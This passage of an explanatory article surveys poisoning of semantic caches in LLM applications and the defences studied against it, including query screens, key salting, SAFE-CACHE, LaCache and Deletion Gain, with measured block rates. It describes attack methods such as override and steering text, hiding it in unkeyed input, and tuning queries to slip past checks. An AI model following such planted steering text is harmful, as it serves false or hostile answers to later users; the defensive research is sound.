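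An operator can measure the cost of isolation by replaying past traffic through a shared cache and then through separate ones. Isolation can cost no more than the cache saves, which in AWS's example is at most about $217 a day. If the assistant handles medical or financial questions, one leaked or poisoned answer could easily cost more than that.

### Sharing only some answers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data, lets a server label each result as public or private, so operators can share some cached results and not others. The MCP PHP SDK's *CacheScope* defines a public result as one that contains nothing specific to the person who asked, so any cache may share it. A private result may be reused only with the same authorisation. The documentation calls the setting "a security boundary, not a performance knob", and the default is private.

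Such labels prevent leaks better than they prevent poisoning. A false statement about the capital of France contains no personal data, so it could correctly be labelled public. To stop poisoning, the operator also has to control who can create a shared entry.

One defence is to use two kinds of cache. The shared cache contains answers that staff have reviewed, and ordinary users can read it but can't add to it. Everything else goes into a private cache for each user or company. The application checks the shared cache first, then the private one.

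This works best when a few questions make up much of the traffic. In the example with 1,000 people, reviewing one answer provides about as many hits as a fully shared cache would. The 20-person question may not be worth a reviewer's time. Reviewed answers also need updating when the facts change.

The operator could find questions worth reviewing by counting how many users ask each one. Popularity alone should not move an answer into the shared cache, because an attacker could use several accounts to raise the count. The reviewer also should not start from a user's stored reply, because the query that produced it may have contained steering text. It is safer to write out the plain question, run the model on it and review the new answer.

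## Checks before an answer is stored

An operator who lets users' questions create shared cache entries needs a way to reject bad entries. An admission check runs after the model replies and before the application saves the reply. It can use the query, the new answer and the identity of the account that sent the request, but not the later questions that will match the entry.

A cached answer becomes harmful when the cache returns it for a later question it doesn't fit. Wu, Wang and colleagues give the example of a query that makes the model introduce Mount Fuji. The query looks harmless and the answer fits it, so the problem appears only when the cache returns that answer to someone who asked for the world's highest mountain.

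Admission checks have two practical advantages. The application can send the reply before running the check, so the user doesn't have to wait for it. And if the check wrongly rejects an entry, the only consequence is another model call when someone repeats the question. An operator can therefore tolerate more false alarms here than in a filter that blocks replies to users.

### What to keep out of a shared cache

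Some admission checks are fixed rules about what the application may save. The attack papers don't measure how much these rules help, but the attacks show why applications need them.

A shared cache should not store answers that depend on who asked or what that person is allowed to read. The Model Context Protocol's labels follow this rule, since a result stays private unless the server marks it public.

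Answers that draw on untrusted documents or tools should also stay out of the shared cache. Hidden instructions in a web page can corrupt the reply to an ordinary question, and no check on the query can detect them. But the application knows which documents and tools it used, so it can exclude an answer if outsiders could have edited any of them. An assistant that answers mostly from the open web would then have little to cache, so a list of trusted sites may be more realistic.

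Users should have no control over how the application writes to the cache. In the attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues, if a genuine answer is already cached, the attacker has to wait for it to expire or send enough new questions to push it out of the cache, which holds 1,000 entries by default in GPTCache. If a request could include a setting to overwrite the cached answer, the attacker would need only one message.

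The cache key should cover everything the user wrote. Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out that some applications build the key from only part of the input, such as the last message of a conversation. An attacker can then put the steering text in the rest of the input, where it affects the model's answer but not the key. In AWS's sample code for conversations, steering text after a message's 200th character would not lower the similarity.

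The application should also normalise its input, which means converting text to one standard form by removing invisible characters, merging repeated spaces and replacing lookalike letters. It should pass the same normalised text to the check, the cache and the model. Otherwise an attacker could hide instructions in characters that the check ignores but the model reads.

Normalisation is a basic precaution, but it won't stop attacks written in plain words. *LaCache* tested a related filter that rejects queries with repeated phrases or unknown words. Adding this filter to the paper's own defence did not measurably improve security and lost some genuine cache hits.

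### Three ways to screen a query

Wu, Wang and colleagues tested three existing defences that judge a query by its text.

A perplexity screen rejects text that a language model finds too unlikely. For a text of *n* tokens *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>*n*</sub>, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log P(*w*<sub>*t*</sub> | earlier tokens))

Here P is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. Fluent text has a much lower perplexity than random strings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest running this screen only when the cache is about to store an entry, using a small model such as GPT-2. They compare the scores of attack queries with those of ordinary questions but don't report how many attacks the screen would catch.

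A paraphrasing screen has an LLM reword the query to try to break the attack. Wu, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the reworded query was no longer similar enough to match the target. They didn't test whether the reworded query still produced the false answer, so paraphrasing may work somewhat better than they reported.

A prompt-injection classifier is a model trained to recognise malicious prompts. The team used three public classifiers and rejected a query if at least two flagged it.

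### Precision, recall and F1

The team scored each screen on three measures. Precision is the share of flagged queries that really are attacks. Recall is the share of attacks that the screen flags. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Against direct instructions, the perplexity screen flagged every attack, so its recall was 1.00. But only 22% of the queries it flagged were attacks, so its precision was 0.22. This gives

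F1 = 2 × 0.22 × 1.00 / (0.22 + 1.00) = 0.36

At that precision, a screen that catches 100 attacks also flags about 355 genuine queries.

The table gives recall followed by F1, for an attacker who doesn't know the embedding model.

| Attack query | Perplexity | Paraphrasing | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 1.00, 0.36 | 0.06, 0.12 | 0.34, 0.51 |
| Supporting background | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.34, 0.51 | 0.00, 0.00 |
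| Override | 1.00, 0.39 | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.98 |
| Average F1 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

All three averages are poor, but for different reasons. The perplexity screen flagged far too many genuine queries, perhaps partly because short questions give a language model little context for predicting the next word. Paraphrasing and the classifiers missed most attacks other than overrides, although their precision was 1.00 when they did catch attacks.

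The perplexity result also depends on the threshold. *LaCache* set its perplexity filter to keep 95% of genuine hits and tested it on attacks optimised for fluency as well as similarity. At that setting, the filter stopped few of them. The match rate fell from 80% to 65% for CacheAttack's collisions, from 91% to 87% for direct instructions and from 95% to 93% for overrides, and it stayed at 97% for supporting background.

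Optimising a query for similarity alone can make it easier to catch. In tests by Wu, Wang and colleagues, paraphrasing stopped 29% of optimised direct instructions and 6% of the versions that copied the question. The classifiers flagged 32% of optimised queries with supporting background and none of the copied versions. An attacker who knows less about the cache may therefore write queries that are harder to screen.

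### Why fluent requests pass

An override tells the model to disregard the question. Genuine users seldom do this, so a classifier can look for it. Paraphrasing probably works because the reworded query keeps the override but drops much of the question, so it no longer resembles the target query.

The other two constructions look like normal use. A paraphrase keeps both the question and the request, so the query still matches. A classifier that flagged all such requests would also flag many genuine ones.

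False alarms matter less when they only keep an answer out of the cache. An operator could refuse to store answers to queries that contain a pasted passage. This would probably lose few useful hits, since other users rarely paste the same passage. The rule would stop many supporting-background attacks, which the classifiers missed completely, but not direct instructions, which add only a few words. Wu, Wang and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

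The classifiers' score of 0.98 overstates the protection gained by blocking overrides alone, because an attacker can switch to another construction. An attacker facing the three classifiers could use supporting background instead, which would lower the success rate on GPTCache by only 16 percentage points. The team adds that its override was simple and that more advanced versions can also evade these defences.

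### Adding a secret to the key

Key salting changes how the cache computes keys, without evaluating the query. The operator picks a random secret string, called a salt, and the cache adds it to every text before computing the embedding, both when storing an entry and when looking one up. An attacker who searches for a collision on their own computer doesn't have the salt, so a query that matches there may not match in the real cache.

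Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested a salt of five random tokens as a defence against CacheAttack. The hit rate fell by 19.2 percentage points with the salt at the start of the text, 9.5 points with it at the end and 21.0 points with it in a labelled field at the start. If the baseline was CacheAttack-2's 83.1%, about 62% of questions still matched a planted entry when the labelled field was used. In the semantic KV cache, the largest reduction was 10.8 points.

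In September 2026, Zhang, Yao and colleagues reported a far better result with a salt at the start of the text. The cache blocked all 798 of their CacheAttack entries.

The similarity threshold probably explains much of the difference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues added the salt but kept the original matching rule, while Zhang, Yao and colleagues added it and then reset the threshold so that the cache rejected 5% of genuine hits.

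Resetting the threshold matters because a shared salt can make any two texts look more alike, just as shared retrieved documents do. If the threshold stays the same, the added similarity could partly offset the harm the salt does to the attacker's query.

The next table shows the effects of the salt and the threshold separately. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned entries that Zhang, Yao and colleagues blocked, first without a salt and then with one.

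| Genuine hits rejected | CacheAttack | Original three constructions | Length-limited queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56.9 → 96.7 | 6.1 → 40.6 | 7.0 → 10.5 |
| 2% | 80.6 → 99.4 | 18.5 → 48.1 | 12.3 → 22.0 |
| 5% | 95.5 → 100 | 37.2 → 61.4 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| 10% | 99.6 → 100 | 62.8 → 81.5 | 43.9 → 58.6 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the stricter threshold already blocked 95.5% of the collisions, so the salt added only the last 4.5 percentage points. At a 1% rate, the salt added almost 40 points. The salt therefore helps most when the operator wants to keep nearly all genuine hits.

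The attackers in the two salting tests also differed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues followed CacheAttack's procedure of testing a candidate on the live cache and trying another if it missed. Zhang, Yao and colleagues used a fixed set of entries built for the unsalted embedding model. Their result shows that a salt breaks existing collisions, but an attacker who keeps trying might still find new ones. Neither paper tested such an attacker against a salted cache with a reset threshold.

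Salting is much weaker against fluent attacks because the attacker's query contains the target question or a rewording of it. The cache adds the same salt to this query and to the later user's, so the two remain similar.

The defence adds little computation because it needs no extra model call. The operator has to keep the salt secret, share it among all servers that use the cache, and recompute every stored key if the salt changes. The operator should also choose a new threshold using genuine questions with the salt added.

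### Grouping questions before caching them

The screens above judge one query at a time. In *Enhancing adversarial resilience in semantic caching for secure retrieval augmented generation systems*, Afiffy, Fakhr and Maghraby (2026) propose SAFE-CACHE, which collects past exchanges and sorts them into groups before it reuses any answer. It works in scheduled updates:

1. The system computes one embedding for each question and its answer together.
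2. It links similar pairs and uses the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds tightly connected groups in a network, to form clusters. Each cluster should represent one question in many wordings.
3. It marks a cluster as noisy if less than 85% of its entries belong to the same class or if their average similarity is below 0.85.
4. It computes new embeddings for the noisy clusters with a model trained to separate genuine rewordings from adversarial ones, then splits those clusters again.
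5. If a cluster has fewer than five examples, a small language model writes more paraphrases for it.
6. It averages the embeddings in each cluster to get a central point, or centroid.

The cache compares each new question with the centroids instead of with individual stored questions. If the closest centroid is similar enough, the cache returns that cluster's answer.

Comparing each question together with its answer helps to separate questions that look alike. The paper gives the example of "Where is your shop?" and "Where is your shop safe?" The first gets directions and the second gets a refusal, so the combined texts differ much more than the questions do.

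The delay also makes attacks harder. Nothing enters the cache until the next update, so the attacker has to send many queries before finding out which ones worked.

Afiffy and colleagues tested this on 300 topics, with 1,800 genuine question-and-answer pairs and 900 adversarial ones. An attack counted as successful if its entry landed in a cluster of genuine entries. In a set-up modelled on GPTCache, 52.77% of the adversarial entries succeeded. SAFE-CACHE reduced this to 14.27%. When GPT-4.1 wrote the adversarial questions, SAFE-CACHE reduced the rate from 59.2% to 20.3%. Leaving the answers out of the embeddings raised SAFE-CACHE's rate from 14.27% to 32.66%, so the answers account for a large part of the benefit.

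Unlike the attack queries in earlier sections, most of these adversarial questions changed one detail of a genuine question, such as asking about the 2023 Super Bowl instead of the 2022 one, or the Nobel Prize for physics instead of chemistry. The test therefore shows how well the system separates similar questions with different answers, but not what happens when an attacker makes the model give a chosen false answer to the same question.

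The proportions also favoured the defence, with six genuine pairs and three adversarial ones per topic. A real attacker could send many more. Suppose the genuine entries are at (1, 0) and the attacker's are at (0.8, 0.6). With six genuine entries and three of the attacker's, the centroid has a similarity of 0.98 to the genuine question and 0.91 to the attacker's. With 18 of the attacker's entries, the similarities are 0.88 and 0.99, so the centroid is closer to the attacker's question.

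Noisy clusters may also be harder to find in a live cache, because the 85% rule requires each entry to be labelled with its class. Researchers have these labels for their test data, but a live cache has them only if someone supplies them.

In a separate test of lookups, Afiffy and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.80. About 8.0% of adversarial questions still matched a centroid, and "cache precision" was 78.0%. The precision figure is hard to interpret. If it means the share of returned answers that were correct, more than a fifth were wrong. But Afiffy and colleagues report that cache precision falls as the threshold rises, as a hit rate normally does.

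The processing times are modest. Clustering 1,800 pairs took about 24 seconds on one graphics processor, refining a noisy cluster took four seconds, and adding paraphrases to a small cluster took about ten. Lookups were no slower than in GPTCache. The larger drawback is that a new question can't produce cache hits until the next update. After a major news event, the model would have to answer the first wave of similar questions one by one.

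### Waiting for several users to ask

The paraphrasing step in SAFE-CACHE could help an attacker. If a poisoned entry is the only one on its topic, the system may write the extra examples that turn it into a full cluster. To save computing time, Afiffy and colleagues suggest the alternative of using only clusters that collect at least five examples from real traffic. This could also serve as a security rule if the system counted different users instead of examples.

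Under such a rule, the application stores an answer only after *m* independent users have asked the question. If *n* people ask it once each before the entry expires, the first *m* requests go to the model and the hit rate is at most 1 − *m*/*n*. With *m* = 5, a question that 1,000 people ask still has a hit rate of 99.5%. For a question that 20 people ask, the rate drops from 95% under ordinary caching to 75%, and a question that only five people ask produces no hits.

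One attacker can get around the rule by using several accounts. If the rule requires five users, an attacker with five accounts can supply all of them before anyone else asks. The rule gives little protection where accounts are free, and more where each one requires a payment or a company login. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that using several accounts also defeats limits on how often one account may ask.

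The application could also require the users' answers to agree before storing one. A single genuine user would then keep the attacker's answer out of the cache if they asked early enough to be counted. But the attacker could also submit a conflicting answer to keep a popular question out of the cache, which would raise the operator's bill.

An attacker gains less by asking first if the application chooses the users at random. Suppose it waits until many accounts have asked a question, picks three of them and stores the answer only if all three received the same one. An attacker who controls 10% of those accounts would fill all three places about 0.1% of the time, and one who controls half would do so 12.5% of the time. To poison the answer to a question that thousands of people ask, an attacker would therefore need hundreds of accounts. A rare question would have much less protection. If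 four accounts ask it and three belong to the attacker, the attacker has a one in four chance of filling all three places.

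## Checks before a stored answer is served

A hit check runs after the cache finds a match and before the user gets the answer. Unlike an admission check, it can compare the stored entry with the new question, which makes some attacks much easier to recognise.

A hit check makes the user wait on every hit, and one as slow as the model would cancel the cache's speed advantage. As with an admission check, rejecting a valid answer only leads to an extra model call.

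### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 10 of a cache's 10,000 hits would return poisoned answers and the rest are valid. A check that catches 90% of poisoned hits and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones would stop 9 of the 10 attacks, but it would also reject about 500 valid answers. Only 9 of its roughly 509 rejections, or 1.8%, would be correct.

The 500 mistakes lead to 500 extra model calls. In AWS's example of an assistant that costs $945 for 100,000 questions, those calls would cost about $4.70, a twentieth of the about $94.50 that the 10,000 hits save.

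A single rejection is still poor evidence against an entry or the account that created it. An operator who deleted every rejected entry would remove about 55 good ones for each bad one.

Most of the tests below set each check to reject 5% of genuine hits.

### Perplexity of the answer given the question

Wu, Wang and colleagues propose a defence that measures the perplexity of the stored answer instead of the query. The scoring model reads the new question first, so the score measures how unlikely the answer is as a reply to that question.

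Suppose an answer has two tokens. After a question the answer fits, each token has a probability of 1/2, so the perplexity is 2. After a second question, the probabilities are 1/50 and 1/2, so the perplexity is 10. A perplexity cut-off of 5 would accept the answer for the first question and reject it for the second.

On 100 randomly chosen questions, this check had F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.92, depending on the attack. The three query screens the team tested averaged 0.37 to 0.53. For direct instructions from an attacker who didn't know the embedding model, precision was 0.92 and recall was 0.84. If the test contained equal numbers of genuine and poisoned pairs, the false-positive rate was about 7%.

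The check works best on factual questions, where a wrong answer is often an unlikely one. The team warns that it is weaker on open-ended questions. If someone asks for the best virtual-reality headset, praise for an obscure brand reads as naturally as praise for a famous one.

Two later papers found the check much weaker. When *LaCache* set it to keep 95% of genuine hits, the match rate of optimised overrides fell only from 95% to 72%. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that, at a 5% false-positive rate, the check blocked 54.6% of entries made with the original three constructions, but only 1.5% of those made with direct instructions.

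The choice of cut-off may explain part of the gap. Wu, Wang and colleagues chose theirs by comparing how well different values separated genuine queries from attacks, while the later papers used only genuine hits. The scoring model, distilgpt2, is also small and probably better at measuring fluency than factual accuracy, and a sentence that names someone's youngest brother is just as fluent with the wrong brother's name.

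### Asking another language model

A language model can check whether the stored question has the same intent as the new one. Wu, Ying and colleagues added such a filter to their test, in which customers wanted to cancel a subscription. After each cache hit, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, checked whether the stored question matched the intent of the new one and added nothing misleading. With the filter, the average share of customer requests that received a poisoned entry fell from 66% to 27%.

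The filter adds between 0.2 and 3 seconds before the reply starts, depending on the model and the platform. Since a full model call may take as little as half a second, the filter can remove most of the time saved by caching. Caching still saves money, because the team estimates the small model's price at about 0.13% of GPT-4.5's. The results cover only attacks, so they don't show how many genuine answers the filter would withhold. GPTCache has accepted the team's patch, which lets operators choose the filter's model and instructions.

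Larger models are not reliably better judges. Zhang, Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-v4-flash the stored question and the new one, and asked it ten times whether reuse was safe. It blocked every CacheAttack entry, but only 69.5% of the original three constructions and 72.3% of the length-limited queries. Each decision took 4.4 seconds.

Adding the stored answer to the judge's instructions made the results worse. With the answer included, DeepSeek voted ten times out of ten to reject 30.1% of the genuine entries from one dataset, so no cut-off could keep the false-positive rate at 5%. Perhaps the judge began to assess the quality of the answer instead of comparing the questions. An operator should test a judge on genuine hits before relying on it.

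### Comparing the start of a fresh answer

*LaCache*, published in August 2026, checks the stored answer against a new one. An attacker controls the wording of their own query, but not what the model writes when another user asks the ordinary question. The check has four steps:

1. The cache finds a stored question that is similar enough to the new one.
2. The model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer to the new question.
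3. The cache embeds those tokens and the first 20 tokens of the stored answer, and compares the two embeddings.
4. If they are similar enough, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise, the model writes a complete answer, which can continue from the tokens it has already produced.

With the BGE embedding model, the paper uses a threshold of 0.80 for the questions and 0.70 for the openings of the answers.

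*LaCache* proves that the check detects an attack with a probability of at least 1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>, where *p*<sub>2</sub> is the chance that the cache treats two clearly different texts as a match. The proof assumes that the harmful answer differs clearly in meaning from the genuine answer and that the difference already shows in the first tokens. The opening must also be long enough. The proof places no limit on how the attacker writes the query, so it also covers attackers who know every model in the system.

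The result depends mostly on the paper's assumptions, though. If two answers differ clearly from the start, comparing their openings will reveal it. The paper estimates *p*<sub>2</sub> as 0 from 500 random pairs of questions, but two answers to the same question are usually more alike than two random questions, even when one is false.

The check stopped nearly all attacks in the tests. The table gives the percentage of queries that matched the target after they had already gotten the harmful answer from the model.

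| Attack, with optimised text | No defence | *LaCache* |
|---|---|---|
| CacheAttack | 80 | 0 |
| Direct instruction | 91 | 4 |
| Supporting background | 97 | 14 |
| Override | 95 | 1 |

Supporting background did best because it led the model to imitate the style of a normal answer, so the openings looked more alike.

The check rejected 7.2% of genuine hits. The rejection rate rose to 12.3% when people asked the same question with different conversational introductions, because the introduction affects how the model begins its reply. It was 12.1% when the operator used a setting that makes the model's wording more varied. Operators can recover these hits by lowering the threshold, but that also lets through more false answers.

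#### Delay and cost

Generating and checking the 20 tokens took 108.5 milliseconds. Speculative decoding, in which a faster component drafts several tokens and the main model verifies them in one pass, cut this to 68.6 milliseconds. A separate small draft model on the same processors cut it to 50.0 milliseconds.

The cost depends on how long the answers are. *LaCache* estimates the average processor time per request as

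*C* = *c*<sub>e</sub> + *h* × *c*<sub>20</sub> + (1 − *ha*) × *D*

Here *c*<sub>e</sub> is the cost of the lookup, *c*<sub>20</sub> the cost of the 20 tokens, *D* the cost of a full answer, *h* the share of requests that match a stored question, and *a* the share of those matches that pass the check.

If a tenth of requests match a stored answer, all the matches pass the check and answers are 256 tokens long, a request takes 142.9 milliseconds of processor time with no cache, 129.4 with an ordinary cache and 131.3 with *LaCache*. *LaCache* therefore keeps about 86% of the time an ordinary cache saves. With 32-token answers, the figures are 22.3, 20.8 and 22.7, so *LaCache* uses slightly more processor time than having no cache. It is better suited to applications that return paragraphs than to those that return a few words.

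#### Harm after the twentieth token

An attacker can try to get past the check by asking the model for a normal answer followed by a harmful statement. *LaCache* tested this with 200 queries, each with an optimised opening that made it match the target question. The model gave the answer the attacker wanted to 33.5% of them, and 50.7% of those answers passed the check, so the attack succeeded 17.0% of the time. Without the optimised opening, the model complied far more often but few queries matched, and the attack succeeded 15.0% of the time.

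The harmful text typically began around the 43rd token. In 29 of the 34 successful cases, the user would have received the full genuine answer first, and the harmful statement often contradicted it. *LaCache* argues that users would find such answers implausible. That is fair for false facts, but an advertisement or a phishing link could follow a correct answer without contradicting it. Checking more tokens would add delay, and an attacker could respond by asking for a longer normal answer.

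Attackers who optimised their queries against both checks did worse. None of 200 CacheAttack queries got through, and only 4 of 200 overrides did. *LaCache* estimates that an attacker who could plant 50 different candidates would get at least one past both checks 19–24% of the time. For an even chance, the attacker would need about 125 to 164 candidates. An operator who looks for similar entries might notice that many.

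The paper also reports results for running the check only when the questions' similarity was below 0.90. This kept 98.2% of genuine hits instead of 92.8%, and fewer than 1% of the attacks got through. But the attackers' search had stopped at a similarity of 0.85. An attacker who knew about the exemption could keep searching for a query above 0.90.

### Deleting parts of the stored question

In September 2026, Zhang, Yao and colleagues proposed a check on cache hits that needs no language model. It assumes that a poisoned question has two parts: a rewording of the target query, which produces the match, and a residual, which makes the model give the attacker's answer. The attacker needs the residual if the model answers every plain rewording correctly.

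The added text weakens the match, so deleting it should make the stored question more similar to the new user's question. A genuine paraphrase usually becomes less similar when part of it is deleted.

For a stored question *k* and a new question *q*, the team defines Deletion Gain as

DG(*k*, *q*) = max<sub>*s*</sub> cos(E(*s*), E(*q*)) − cos(E(*k*), E(*q*))

E is the embedding, and *s* runs over shortened versions of the stored question. The formula takes the shortened version closest to the new question and measures how much closer it is than the full stored question.

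The simplified picture in which the vectors for a text's parts add up shows why this works. If the new question is at (4, 0), a poisoned question that combines a rewording at (4, 0) with a residual at (0, 3) is at (4, 3), and the similarity between the two questions is 0.8. Deleting the residual raises the similarity to 1, so the Deletion Gain is 0.2. Deleting only half of the residual still gives a gain of 0.14, so the search doesn't have to find the residual's exact boundary.

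A genuine paraphrase might have parts at (2, 1) and (2, −1), which sum to (4, 0) and have a similarity of 1. Deleting either part lowers the similarity to 0.89, so the Deletion Gain is −0.11.

The team proves a version of this tolerance. If the rewording is closer to the new question than the full text is by some margin, and a shortened version is within distance ε of the rewording, the Deletion Gain is at least the margin minus ε. It is therefore positive whenever ε is smaller than the margin.

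To produce the shortened versions, the defence divides the stored question into four roughly equal segments and, separately, into two-word segments. It then takes every unbroken run of segments except the whole question. Four segments give nine such runs. The application embeds these versions when it stores the entry, so checking a hit only requires comparing existing vectors.

#### The Answer Check

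People often add harmless phrases such as "please tell me" to a question, and deleting these also raises the similarity. Used alone, Deletion Gain rejected between 47.7% and 94.3% of genuine entries that contained such phrases. The Answer Check therefore tests whether the deleted text had any effect on the stored answer *y*. It uses two measures:

- Answer deletion loss is cos(E(*k*), E(*y*)) − cos(E(*s*\*), E(*y*)), where *s*\* is the shortened version that produced the Deletion Gain. It is high if deleting the text makes the question less similar to the answer.
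- Echo is the number of words in the deleted text that also appear in the stored answer but not in the new question. Common words such as "the" don't count.

The cache rejects a hit if the Deletion Gain exceeds its threshold and either the answer deletion loss exceeds its own threshold or Echo is at least 1. With the Answer Check, the false-positive rate on entries with harmless phrases fell to between 5.7% and 12.9%.

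The next table gives five decisions from the paper. The thresholds varied slightly between datasets, but were at most 0.003 for Deletion Gain and about 0.02 for answer deletion loss.

| Stored question | Similarity, full text | Similarity, best shortened text | Deletion Gain | Answer deletion loss | Echo | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when a man died, with a planted year | 0.974 | 0.996 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 1 | Reject |
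| Asks for an actor's youngest brother, with a planted name | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 2 | Reject |
| CacheAttack text that matches a question about a bridge | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.018 | 0.069 | 7 | Reject |
| Asks for the name of John Adams's wife | 0.996 | 0.995 | −0.001 | 0.005 | 0 | Serve |
| Asks for the longest English word, with "please tell me" | 0.939 | 0.986 | 0.048 | −0.024 | 0 | Serve |

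The planted year shows why the Answer Check needs both measures. Its answer deletion loss was just below the threshold, but the year appeared in the stored answer, so Echo flagged it. The question about the longest word had the largest Deletion Gain of the five, but the cache still served its answer because "please tell me" had no visible effect on that answer.

#### Block rates and cost

At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the defence blocked 82.0% of the length-limited queries and reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish from 30.0% to 0.6%. It blocked 95.6% of the original three constructions, reducing their success rate from 80.2% to 2.6%, and 98.2% of the CacheAttack entries, reducing theirs from 91.6% to 1.4%. The length-limited queries had the lowest block rate but also the lowest final success rate, because most of those that passed the check had already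 failed to draw the false answer.

These results are for the embedding model e5. With three other models, the defence blocked 70.5–79.8% of the length-limited queries. On questions from Quora, it blocked only 65.4%, while a stricter similarity threshold blocked 51.2%. Results are therefore likely to vary with the traffic, and an operator needs genuine hits from their own application to set the thresholds.

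Each check took between 0.021 and 0.115 milliseconds, about a thousandth of *LaCache*'s delay. The extra embeddings take up 11 to 104 kilobytes per entry, or at most about 104 megabytes for a cache with GPTCache's default limit of 1,000 entries. In a replay of one traffic stream through GPTCache, the defence stopped every poisoned answer, and the share of questions the cache answered fell from 100% to 92.6%.

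The length-limited queries and the three constructions planted short wrong answers to factual questions, so the tests are weaker evidence about some other kinds of harm. An attacker who wants the cache to store a refusal could use steering words that never appear in the refusal. Echo would not react, and the defence would depend on answer deletion loss. The defence also can't detect a plain question that the model already answers wrongly, because there is nothing to delete.

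#### Attackers who know about the check

Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested five ways of evading the defence. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | Deletion Gain and Answer Check |
|---|---|---|
| Steering text after the question | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Steering text scattered through the question | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Steering text repeated in several places | 40.5 | 0.5 |
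| Candidates revised using their Deletion Gain scores | 26.2 | 2.5 |
| Suffix optimised against the later user's exact question | 58.7 | 8.7 |

Scattering the steering text made it harder to isolate, and the defence blocked only 64.5% of those attempts. But scattering also stopped the model from following the instructions, so the attack failed even without a defence.

In the attack with revised candidates, the attacker knew the thresholds and how the defence divides questions. At least one candidate passed the check for 180 of 200 targets, but only 17 of the 1,360 candidates that passed had produced the false answer. The attacker seems to face a trade-off between hiding the steering text and making it work.

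However, this attacker had only two rounds and was improving. The share of matching candidates that passed the check rose from 16.2% to 22.4%, and the share of those containing the false answer rose from 0.70% to 1.65%. More rounds, or a model that follows scattered instructions better, might produce a stronger attack.

The most successful attacker knew exactly what the later user would type. This is unusual for long questions but realistic for short, popular ones. The test covered only 48 targets.

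### Why the two evaluations disagree

Zhang, Yao and colleagues also ran the competing hit checks on their own attack entries. The table gives the percentage of entries that each check blocked at a 5% false-positive rate. The implication test uses a small model to score whether each question logically implies the other.

| Check | Length-limited queries | Original three constructions | CacheAttack | Delay per hit |
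|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer perplexity | 40.8 | 54.6 | 47.6 | About 10 ms |
| Implication test | 68.5 | 67.5 | 87.8 | – |
| DeepSeek judge | 72.3 | 69.5 | 100 | 4,440 ms |
| *LaCache* | 39.3 | 36.8 | 100 | 108.5 ms |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 82.0 | 95.6 | 98.2 | 0.02–0.12 ms |

Both papers find that *LaCache* stops CacheAttack completely, but they disagree about the fluent attacks. *LaCache* reports that at most 14% of harmful entries still matched, while the later paper finds that the defence blocked fewer than 40%.

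The main reason is probably that the two papers tested different kinds of planted answers. *LaCache*'s attackers planted adverts, refusals, insults and other replies that were little like the genuine answer, while the later paper's attackers usually changed one fact. A sentence that gives the wrong date for someone's death shares nearly all its words with the correct one, so it breaks *LaCache*'s assumption that planted and genuine answers differ clearly.

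*LaCache* itself includes two false answers that its cache would serve. The false answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a similarity of 0.824 to the genuine answer, and the false claim that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius has a similarity of 0.827. The paper contrasts these with the higher scores of genuine answers, 0.969 and 0.952, but both false answers are well above the threshold of 0.70 that it uses with the same models.

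The papers also count different things. *LaCache* counts only entries that contain the harmful answer, while the later paper's block rate counts every attack query, including those that the model answered correctly and *LaCache* should let through. *LaCache* cut the success rate of the length-limited attacks from 30.0% to 5.6%, so it stopped about 81% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. For the original three constructions, it cut the rate from 80.2% to 44.9%, stopping only 44%. The gap is narrower when only successful attacks are counted, but it is still large.

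Neither a different threshold nor a return to a BGE embedding model would have closed the gap. *LaCache* accepted a false-positive rate of 7.2% in its own tests, while the later paper held it to 5%, which makes any check look somewhat weaker. The later paper also used a different embedding model, e5. But its overall score for how well *LaCache* separates fluent attacks from genuine hits was about 0.76 with e5 and 0.75–0.76 with a BGE model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

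Each team tested its own defence and found it the best. The later paper shares three authors with CacheAttack and introduced the length-limited queries, so its authors designed the defence and two of the three attacks. The new defence also did well against the third attack, which came from Wu, Wang and colleagues. No outside group has yet compared the two defences.

The two checks could complement each other. Deletion Gain searches the stored question for steering text, so it can't detect an attack if the application left part of the attacker's input out of the key. *LaCache* examines the answers, so it could still catch such an attack if the false answer starts differently. Deletion Gain is the lighter check, so running it first would avoid *LaCache*'s delay on every hit it rejects. If each check wrongly rejected a different 5% of genuine hits, together they would reject about 10%.

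### Wrong answers without an attacker

The example of 10,000 hits assumed that every hit except the 10 attacks was valid. In real caches, a much larger share of hits can be invalid. Zhang, Yao and colleagues used e5 and a threshold of 0.90 to replay 63,796 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Even without an attacker, 84.2% of the hits were invalid. The figure was 85.8% for a set of search queries and 46.7% for a set of classification tasks.

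The LMArena figure of 84.2% is far higher than the error rate in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, which tested nearly the same prompts with a looser threshold of 0.80 and found wrong answers to 11.4% of requests. The papers used different versions of e5, which give different scores to the same pair of texts. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* also stored every request, including those that had already matched, so later questions had more good matches to choose from. It also reports that human readers found errors in the benchmark's labels, which make the measured error rates too high. The 84.2% therefore applies to one set-up and not to semantic caches in general, but it shows that a threshold that looks plausible can fail badly.

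Deletion Gain and the Answer Check catch only some of these mistakes, so a cache that is safe from poisoning can still give many wrong answers. On the LMArena prompts, they rejected 30.6% of hits, most of them invalid. Judging by the false-positive rates, they caught roughly a third of the invalid hits there, a tenth in the classification tasks and 3% among the search queries, where two short searches for different things may contain no extra text to delete.

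#### Training a check on the application's own mistakes

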